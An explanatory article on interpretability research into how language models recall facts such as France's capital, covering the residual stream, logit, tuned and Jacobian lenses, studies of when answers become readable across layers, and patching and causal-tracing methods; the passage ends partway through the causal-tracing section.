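# What a language model knows about a fact: reading its activations on "The capital of France is"

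## The prompt, the final token and what "knowing" could mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, which number in the billions in most current systems, so that it assigns high probability to the pieces that actually came next in a very large body of writing. Developers don't enter facts one by one, but a capable model given the words "The capital of France is" will usually continue with "Paris". The fact must therefore be recoverable from the parameters and the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt.

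Mechanistic interpretability takes this computation apart to study how it works. Its researchers have an advantage over people who study brains. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a researcher with access to a model can inspect every intermediate vector, alter any part of it, and run the model again from exactly the same starting state.

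Capital cities suit this kind of work because each fact has a subject (France), a relation (has as capital) and an attribute (Paris), and an experimenter can swap "France" for "Poland" without changing the rest of the sentence. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) uses "The capital of France is" as its running example.

### From five tokens to one vector

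A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words and word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the detailed work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits this prompt into five: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". Tokenizers split rarer names into fragments. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

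The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and the token's row becomes the starting vector at its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the residual stream at one layer and one position, or any other intermediate vector the model computes.

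Two sorts of component write to the residual stream. The attention heads carry information between positions. At the position of "is", a head scores each of the five tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, after multiplying them by a learned matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at position $i$ as

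$$a_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the learned matrix. If a head at "is" put a weight of 0.8 on "France", most of its output would normally be a transformed copy of the vector at "France". The weights settle where the information comes from and the matrix settles what part of it gets through, and Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations.

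The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One common reading treats this as a lookup in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the better the pattern matches, the more of the corresponding row of the second matrix goes into the output. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes two roles for MLPs in factual recall, combining features that are already present and retrieving facts associated with them.

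Put together, a layer's output vector is its input plus the head outputs plus the MLP output:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. In GPT-2 the MLP takes the vector after the heads have added to it, while in GPT-J, another model that Geva and colleagues studied, the heads and the MLP take the same input. The equation leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each component.

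Because every step is an addition, the last vector at a position is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its last vector at "is" is a sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (ignoring constant bias terms). The computation behind this sum is still complicated, since each term depends nonlinearly on earlier ones. The individual numbers in the vector don't have to mean anything either. Elhage and colleagues note that the model would behave identically if one rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, so researchers mostly look for meaningful directions in the space.

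The same description serves for newer systems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, treats the residual stream as a memory shared by all layers. Some recent models depart from the equation, though. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that replaces the plain MLP with a mixture of experts, many smaller networks of which only some run for a given token, and widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. Its update is

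$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $X_\ell$ stacks the parallel vectors, $A_\ell$ blends them into one input for the layer function $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the result back among the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with each other. With the mixing weights held fixed, the last state is still a sum of layer outputs, but each output has gone through all the later mixing on the way.

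This affects how far older findings apply. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, zeroed two streams at a time and then restored one of them. This undid between 58% and 84% of the disruption on average, depending on the pair, so the streams overlap a good deal but aren't interchangeable. They couldn't run the usual factual-recall test because their model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts.

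### From scores to probabilities

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at each position by the unembedding, a fixed matrix that yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 8, 5 and 2. ("The" is plausible because the sentence could continue "the city of Paris".) The exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 7.4, which sum to about 3,137. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 95% for "Paris", 4.7% for "Lyon" and 0.2% for "the".

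The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits changes nothing, and each gap of 3 points multiplies the odds by about 20. A raw logit for "Paris" is therefore hard to interpret by itself, so Lv and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they compare anything. The probabilities also depend on the size of the vocabulary. If we add 50,000 other tokens to the toy example, each with a logit of −2, their combined probability exceeds that of "Paris", which drops to about 30% even though its logit is still 8, the highest of all.

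### Two places to read

The model predicts the next token at every position. At "France" it predicts what follows "The capital of France", and at "is" it predicts what follows the whole prompt. Its answer therefore comes only from the last layer's vector at the final token, "is".

The starting vector at "is" contains nothing about France, because it comes from the same row of the embedding matrix as it would in "My sister is". Whatever the model uses to favour "Paris" has to come from earlier positions, and only attention heads can move it. The causal mask, a rule built into the architecture, stops any position from drawing on later ones, so "is" can draw on all five tokens but "France" only on the first four. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the model must therefore move everything relevant to the next token into the final token's vector, one way or another. That vector is a good place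 to start for a researcher who wants to know what the model is about to output, and on what basis.

Many studies read a different position, the last token of the subject's name. "France" is a single token, so there is only one position to choose, but in a longer name the last token is the first position where the whole name is available. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* gives an idealized account of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". In it, a head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP there combines the two names and retrieves the link to basketball, and a second head carries the result to "plays". In this account, the last token of the name holds the information gathered about the entity, while the final token of the prompt holds what is needed for the prediction.

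The two readings can differ a lot, and the wording of the prompt affects both. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the vector at "France" may already reflect the question. In "France has its capital in", the causal mask prevents this because "capital" comes after "France". The second wording, or a comparison of several, is therefore better for studying what a model holds about France in general.

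### Five claims in one sentence

"The model knows the capital of France" sounds like a single claim. Researchers use it for at least five:

1. The model outputs "Paris" when it completes the prompt.
2. Someone can decode "Paris" from the model's activations.
3. The decoded information causes the answer, so that changing it changes what the model outputs.
4. The same representation serves other questions about France, such as its currency or its continent.
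5. The representation survives changes of context, such as a rewording or unrelated text before the question.

The later sections test these claims in turn. Each claim needs different evidence, and a result that supports one may not settle the others.

The oldest and easiest test of whether a model knows a fact is to check its output. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this test to a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in sentences like "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may fill that blank with "Berlin" and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", and it is unclear which answer should count.

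*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge for that question as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, if the correct answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris" and the wrong ones are "Lyon", "London" and "Marseille", there are six pairs. If "the city of Paris" scores lower than "Lyon" but the correct answer scores higher in the other five pairs, the model gets 5/6. Its knowledge of the fact is the average of these fractions over different phrasings of the question.

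The definition works with any scoring method, and this lets Gekhman and colleagues compare what a model outputs with what someone can decode from it. One set of scores used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a linear classifier that they trained on its activations, a simple example of a probe. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The classifier ranked answers better in all three, by 40% on average in relative terms, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions it put the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. So decodable information can be present when the output is wrong. (None of the questions was about capitals, which are far easier.)

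Decoding can also mislead, because a probe may detect something that merely coincides with its target. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The training data included statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. On a set of common facts, adding sentences with "not" lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Lenses avoid this problem because they translate an activation into a ranked list of tokens without training on labelled facts, but they have other problems.

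The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires both that an activation carry information about something and that the system use that information for its task. Use is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention. In a grammatical case, Herrmann and Levinstein explain, one would edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular and see whether the model now prefers "is" to "are". For "The capital of France is", one would replace whatever represents France with its counterpart for Poland and see whether the model answers "Warsaw". Harding also requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, which would help explain why a model might answer "Lyon". *Representation in large language models* drops this condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success in a narrow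 task.

Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Under some of the philosophical accounts of knowledge they review, it can't, because a belief must fit with whatever follows from it, or at least support correct predictions on related matters. Their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists found that the two groups prefer different definitions of knowledge, so we can't settle the question by appealing to the meaning of "know". Correct answers to related questions are evidence about a model's behaviour, but a model could get France's capital, currency and language right through three unrelated mechanisms. The claim that one representation serves all three is about the model's internals. It is also the claim closest to talk of a "world model", a term with several competing definitions.

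Stability across contexts is the hardest of the five to state properly. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the measured belief stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, which seems right. But they don't require stability over time, arguing that such requirements are less widely accepted than requirements on beliefs at a single moment, and that interpretability techniques are still too immature to measure it well. They also note that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on new information in its prompt. If the text before the question comes from a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon, a good model should answer "Lyon", and a representation that stayed the same would be a defect. A fair test therefore has to specify which changes of context should change the measured belief.

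## Reading the likely next word at each layer

The model converts a vector into next-word probabilities only after the last layer. But every vector in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can apply the same conversion earlier, for example to the vector at "is" after layer 5 or 20. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer, and the rank of "Paris" in those lists shows roughly how the prediction develops across layers. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all work this way, and differ mainly in how they account for the layers between the vector and the output.

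### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. Let $x^\ell$ be the vector at the final token after layer $\ell$, written as a column, $N$ the normalization that precedes the output, and $W_U$ the unembedding. The lens computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(x^\ell)\big)$$

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the normalization used in many current models as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is a single number that measures the size of the vector and $\Gamma$ rescales each coordinate by a learned amount. Dividing by $r(z)$ divides every token's score by the same number, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. $\Gamma$ can change the ranking, which is a reason to keep the normalization even though some descriptions of the lens, such as the one in *LLM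 Microscope* (2025), omit it.

The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers add to the stream. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating the remaining layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where little remains to be added, but poor near the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the stream at layer 2 may hold low-level information about positions in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, in which case the lens prints gibberish.

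In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. They also warn about representational drift, where a model may use different directions to represent the same thing at different layers.

Even a readable list of top-ranked tokens can be misleading. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. So if "Paris" is missing from the list at some layer, the model may still hold everything it needs to produce "Paris" later.

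### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds a fixed vector $b_\ell$ (the bias), and then proceeds as before:

$$\text{TunedLens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so that the lens's distribution $q$ comes as close as possible to the distribution $p$ that the model finally outputs. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

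$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. Take the earlier toy vocabulary, where the model gives "Paris" 95%, "Lyon" 4.7% and "the" 0.2%. A lens that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.34, and training would push it towards the model's figures.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) measures the effect of the correction by comparing the two lenses on 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens ranked the actual next token first 10.8% of the time, and the tuned lens did so 19.0% of the time. After the last layer, both scored 39.0% because there was nothing left to correct.

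But a lens trained to predict the output can succeed without reading anything the model has computed so far. The clearest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared all three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. One prompt was a two-hop question, whose answer ("red") depends on an unstated intermediate fact (Mars). From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers.

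Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. Their explanation is that the early vector already indicates what kind of token will come, and the lens outputs the most likely token of that kind. Something similar could happen with "The capital of France is". Suppose the vector at "is" indicates that a European capital should come next, while the information about France is still at another position. A tuned lens could already rank "Paris" highly, because "Paris" often follows such vectors in text.

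Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the matrix $A_\ell$ did almost nothing, and removing the bias made the tuned lens's readings nearly identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at those depths therefore came from the bias, which reflects how common each token is and is the same for every prompt. So we can learn little about the prompt from the tokens the tuned lens lists there.

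### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also corrects for the later layers, but it derives the correction from what those layers do to a change in the vector. Nudge one number in an intermediate vector slightly, and the numbers in the final-layer vectors shift. The Jacobian is the table of these effects: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th final number per unit of change in the $j$-th intermediate one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, over every position $t$ where one could make the nudge, and over every position $t'$ from there onwards where it could have an effect:

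$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

$$\text{JLens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell\, x^\ell)\big)$$

Here $x^L$ is the final-layer vector. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

A stream of just two numbers shows what the matrix does (ignoring normalization). Suppose the unembedding takes the score of "Paris" from the second number, and the one remaining layer adds twice the first number to the second. If the vector before that layer is (3, 0), the final vector is (3, 6) and "Paris" scores 6. The logit lens gives it 0, because the second number is still 0. The Jacobian of the remaining layer is

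$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying (3, 0) by it gives (3, 6), so the J-lens gets the right score.

Suppose the layer does this only in sentences about capitals, which make up a tenth of the contexts in the average. The entry of 2 becomes 0.2, so the J-lens gives "Paris" a score of 0.6 even in a sentence where the model will give it 6. The lens measures what a vector tends to make the model output across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes this tendency with how the model happens to use the vector in that prompt.

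Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. Researchers can therefore edit activations along these directions as well as read from them. For example, exchanging the vector for France with the one for China can change which capital the model outputs. Gurnee and colleagues' tests suggest that the logit and tuned lenses can also be used for editing, but with less effect. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, draws a sharper distinction, saying that the other two lenses largely lack this use.

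The contrast between a causal lens and a trained one is also less sharp in theory than it sounds. Suppose activations $x$ followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the output $g$ depended on $x$ alone. Then Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)\,g(x)\big]$$

The left side is an average derivative, like the J-lens, and the right side gives the coefficients of the best linear fit to the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of link to explain why the J-lens works as a readout, and describes how the J-lens differs from the best linear readout when activations aren't Gaussian or the later layers aren't linear. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the output also depends on vectors at other positions, so fitting the output and averaging derivatives can give quite different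 lenses.

The best lens depends on what it is used for. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate result found in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens recovered these results best on all six sets, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions, and the tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it worse than the logit lens did through most of the network. The J-lens was also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

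The team that invented the J-lens made these comparisons, mostly on its own company's models, but others can run the lens on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, applies it to Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer Google model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens listed words like "been" and "not" in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens, averaged over 616 Wikipedia passages, ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but the pattern matches the one in Claude.

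For "The capital of France is", all three lenses should list "Paris" as a likely next word in the late layers. If "Paris" first appears at different layers in different lenses, an early appearance in the tuned lens is the weakest evidence that the model has retrieved the fact.

### How "Berlin" appears in Llama-2-7B

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a post from a 2023 research programme, applies the logit lens at the final token of "The capital of Germany is", which differs from the running example only in the country. The model is Llama-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

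After the first layer, the top token is "nt", because that layer approximates a table of which token most often follows which, and "nt" often follows "is" in "isnt". By layer 11, the top tokens include words for cities in other languages, "Metropol" and "grad". By layer 14, relevant words appear in English. At layer 19, the notions of "capital" and "Germany" first combine into "Berlin", and over layers 20 to 24 the probability of "Berlin" rises from under 1% to 96%. It then falls somewhat as continuations such as "a", "the", "one", "home" and "located" become more likely.

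The probability could climb this quickly even if the model made steady progress at each layer. Suppose the log-odds of "Berlin" against all other tokens combined rose by 2 at every layer. Starting from 1%, its probability would rise to 7%, 36%, 80% and then 97%. The post gives only the probabilities at the start and end of the climb, which fit this steady growth as well as they fit a jump at one layer.

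An intervention supports the reading at layer 14. The author took activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" and mixed them into the output of the attention heads. At layer 13, this made the model continue with "the most popular city in the world". At layer 14, it continued with "the city of Paris", then output that Paris is the capital of the United States too. The mixing therefore pushed the model towards Paris but did not keep its geography correct. The result still suggests that information about the country can change the answer at layer 14.

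In the same post, the attention output at layer 24 contained countries or places for all sorts of prompts. It linked pineapples to Hawaii, for example, although the model continued with text about eating them fresh or cooking with them. A place name at an intermediate layer may therefore be only an association that later layers discard.

The probability of "Berlin" falls after layer 24, but the model isn't necessarily less sure of the capital. The vector at the final token is used to predict the next word, which depends on more than the fact. "The capital of Germany is a city of 3.7 million people" is also a normal sentence, so a model trained on text has to give "a" some probability. When the logits of words like "a" and "the" rise, the probability of "Berlin" can drop even if its own logit doesn't. The gap between the logits of "Berlin" and other cities, such as "Munich" or "Paris", is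 a better measure of the fact because the rise of "a" and "the" doesn't affect it.

The same mixture appears in Mamba-2, an architecture that uses a running state in place of attention. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to this model. For prompts about capitals, the top tokens at layer 33 of 48 were "located", "situated" and "location". The correct capital levelled off at ranks 3 to 5 and never came first. The model fails on capitals if only the top token counts, but a rank of 3 to 5 out of tens of thousands of tokens is very unlikely to be luck.

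### Do answers appear only at the last layer?

In Llama-2-7B, "Berlin" was clearly readable seven layers before the end. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) reports that this is unusual, and that correct answers are usually not readable in the intermediate layers and appear abruptly at the end, a pattern it calls late crystallization.

Gao tested open models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. For each question, Gao took the first token of the correct answer and used the logit lens to find the earliest layer at which that token ranked in the top ten. If the token never ranked that high before the final layer, Gao recorded the final layer.

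| Model | Layers | Correct answers never in the top ten before the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 64.7% of the answers did not appear even among the top hundred predictions. On 1,200 exam questions from MMLU, 98.2% of the answers did not appear among the same model's top ten.

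Gao's rule doesn't check whether the answer ever appears, so an answer that jumps to first place at the last layer gets the same score as one the model never ranks highly. The second case is probably common here, since Qwen2.5-7B chose the one correct option for only 22% of TruthfulQA questions in Gao's test. So "85.9% of correct answers" refers to answers that the benchmark counts as correct, and the model may not have been about to give most of them.

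Gao's own control experiment shows that a model can score 100% on this measure without having the answer. To test whether late appearance is specific to facts, Gao ran the same measurement on a task where models label the sentiment of film reviews. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.5%, which Gao takes as evidence that it is. Pythia and Gemma scored 100%, but Gao excludes them because they can't do the task without examples. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but Gao doesn't apply the same exclusion to the factual questions.

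The results also depend on which token is measured. Most reference answers in TruthfulQA are full sentences, and the first token is often a word like "The" or "No", which carries little of the fact. The choice of token may also explain Gao's finding that answers about logic appear at layer 22 of 28 on average, while answers about history appear only at the last layer. Gao attributes the difference to the model computing answers about logic but remembering answers about history. However, many of the logic questions ask whether one statement follows from another, so their answers can begin with "Yes", which the form of the question already makes likely.

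To check whether the logit lens was at fault, Gao repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B with a tuned lens. The tuned lens found no answer before the final layer in 85.7% of questions, almost the same share as the logit lens. But the two lenses mostly found early answers to different questions. They gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions. Even if that was the final layer every time, for at least 11% of all questions the tuned lens must have found an early answer where the logit lens found none, and both lenses found one for at most about 3%.

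The two lenses also differ in when the answer appears. Gao's averages imply that, when an answer did appear, it was around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. Some of the early hits may just be common first words, given the bias that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers. The tuned lens is designed to reproduce the model's output, so we shouldn't expect it to show an answer that the model wasn't going to give.

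Another of Gao's results suggests that wording plays a large part. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, the share fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. This training seems unlikely to have more than doubled the number of facts the model retrieves before its last layer. More plausibly, the instruction-trained model was about to answer the question directly, so the lens could detect the answer.

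None of this shows that answers are present early. If a lens doesn't show the answer, the vector may contain it in a form the lens can't read, or may not contain it yet. Other kinds of evidence are needed to distinguish these cases.

The Mamba-2 experiment shows that a lens can miss a lot of information in the activations. At layer 3, a classifier identified from the activations, with 94% accuracy, whether a prompt was about capitals, languages, chemical elements, writers or colours, while the logit lens printed fragments like "acerb" and "PDATE" for the capitals. But the classifier identified only the kind of question, which a word like "capital" in the prompt could reveal by itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the answer was there. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes a readout better suited to detecting the answer. It represents each answer by an average of the model's own intermediate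 activations, so it doesn't depend on the unembedding.

To address the same ambiguity in the first third of Claude's layers, where the J-lens shows mostly noise, Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that didn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a weighted mixture of the starting vectors of two country names and varied the weights. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. J-lens output becomes readable at the same layer, so the noise before it probably reflects a real change in the model as well as the limits of the lens. They leave open the possibility that earlier layers contain some verbal content in a form the lens misses.

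Patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, gives the most direct evidence of when an answer reaches the end of the prompt. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) compares activations from a run on the same fact with activations from a run on a different fact of the same relation, such as Poland's capital instead of France's. At 40% to 50% of the way through the layers, the activation from the same fact restored the original behaviour only slightly better, by 0.02. In the final quarter, the advantage was 0.80. This supports a weaker version of Gao's claim: the vector from which the model produces its answer holds little usable information about the particular fact at mid-depth but a lot in the last quarter. That quarter spans several layers, which is enough for a rise like that of "Berlin".

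Even if "Paris" becomes the likely next word at "is" only in late layers, the vector at "France" may contain information about Paris many layers earlier. A lens applied only at "is" can't detect that information, however well it corrects for later layers.

### Names longer than one token

The three lenses rank single tokens. This is fine for "Paris", but a tokenizer may split "Ouagadougou" into several pieces, and then a lens can show at best the first piece, which other words may share. Gurnee and colleagues describe a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, for which the J-lens could show only "phot". They also tried a supplement called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the activations just before it, and turned the averages into directions. The template lens showed "photosynthesis"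 as a whole word, but it works only for words on the list.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, introduce the Entity Lens, a tool for getting a model to write out a name from a single activation. They take the activation at the last token of the name, feed it back into the model as if it were an input token, and follow it with a learned vector that prompts the model to write the name. They train one such vector per layer and keep the model itself fixed.

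The best models Morand and colleagues tested (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, all small by current standards) exactly reproduced up to 65% of names from news text using only the last token's activation. When Phi-2 could also copy from the surrounding text, it reached 93%. In a control with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% from the activation alone, so the activation at the end of a name contains far more information about the earlier tokens than the one at the end of an arbitrary sequence. A name's frequency in a large body of training text affected accuracy more than its length in tokens. For rare names, the last activation often didn't contain the whole name, and Morand and colleagues conclude that the model uses attention to copy these names from the text when it needs them.

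Averaging the activations over all tokens of a name made the name easier to reproduce but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country. The activation at the last token worked better for finding the country. With it, a linear map from landmarks to countries (for example, from the Eiffel Tower to France), trained on 50 examples, produced exact matches 74% of the time. So the activation that makes a name easiest to read may not hold the most information about the thing named.

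The Entity Lens works on any token. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it gave "Paris" for "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at the word "landmark", though neither name appears in the text. The activation at "landmark" may already have contained "Eiffel Tower", but the lens runs the activation through the whole model again, and the model could have retrieved the name during that second run. The control with random sequences doesn't rule this out, because it tests whether the model can repeat tokens it has read, and it hadn't read "Eiffel Tower" here. The lens also returns only one name, so it doesn't show whether the Louvre was a close second.

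## How "France" reaches the final token and becomes "Paris"

A lens can show the layer where "Paris" becomes readable at the token "is", but not which earlier activations caused this. To find out, researchers change one part of the computation and measure the effect on the answer. Most of these experiments compare two runs of the same model, such as one on "The capital of France is" and one on "The capital of Poland is".

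### Patching, path patching and attention knockout

To patch an activation, an experimenter records the vector at "Poland" after layer 10, then runs the model on the France prompt and replaces the vector at "France" after layer 10 with the recorded one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now predicts "Warsaw", the prediction depended on the country information in that vector. If it still predicts "Paris", the information may already have moved to "is", or the later layers may get it from somewhere else.

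Lv and colleagues instead replace the activation with its average over many prompts about different countries, which removes the country's identity but keeps what the prompts share. They subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from the answer's logit, then measure the relative change in the result. If this figure for "Paris" falls from 12 to 9, the effect is 9/12 − 1, or −25%.

Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from a change. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the logit of "Paris" directly, and its output also causes a later MLP to add another 2. Replacing the head's output removes all 5 points. Path patching replaces it only along a chosen path, such as the one from the head straight to the unembedding, and leaves the later MLP with its original input. That removes only 3 points, the head's direct effect. (Direct logit attribution measures the same direct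 path from a single run.)

Attention knockout blocks the movement of information between positions. Geva and colleagues set a head's score for a chosen position to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives that position a weight of zero. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so blocking one position amplifies the others. If a head at "is" puts 0.5 on "The", 0.3 on "France" and 0.2 on "is", blocking "France" raises the other two to 0.71 and 0.29. Information can also travel through a third position in an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues block several neighbouring layers at once.

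Patching an activation tests whether the information is there at that layer, while a knockout tests whether it moves at that layer.

### Causal tracing

The best-known use of patching on facts is causal tracing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs. The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every activation. The corrupted run adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, here "France", so that the model usually loses the answer. The third run is corrupted in the same way, except that the experimenter restores one activation to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

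$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the activation at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. This effect at the subject in the middle layers was the new finding. Restoring activations at the final token in the last layers also helped, as one would expect right before the output.

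Meng and colleagues then tested which components were responsible. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an activation while holding the MLPs above it, at the same position, to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. This suggests that the middle MLPs at the subject process the name in a way the model needs to produce the answer, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers.

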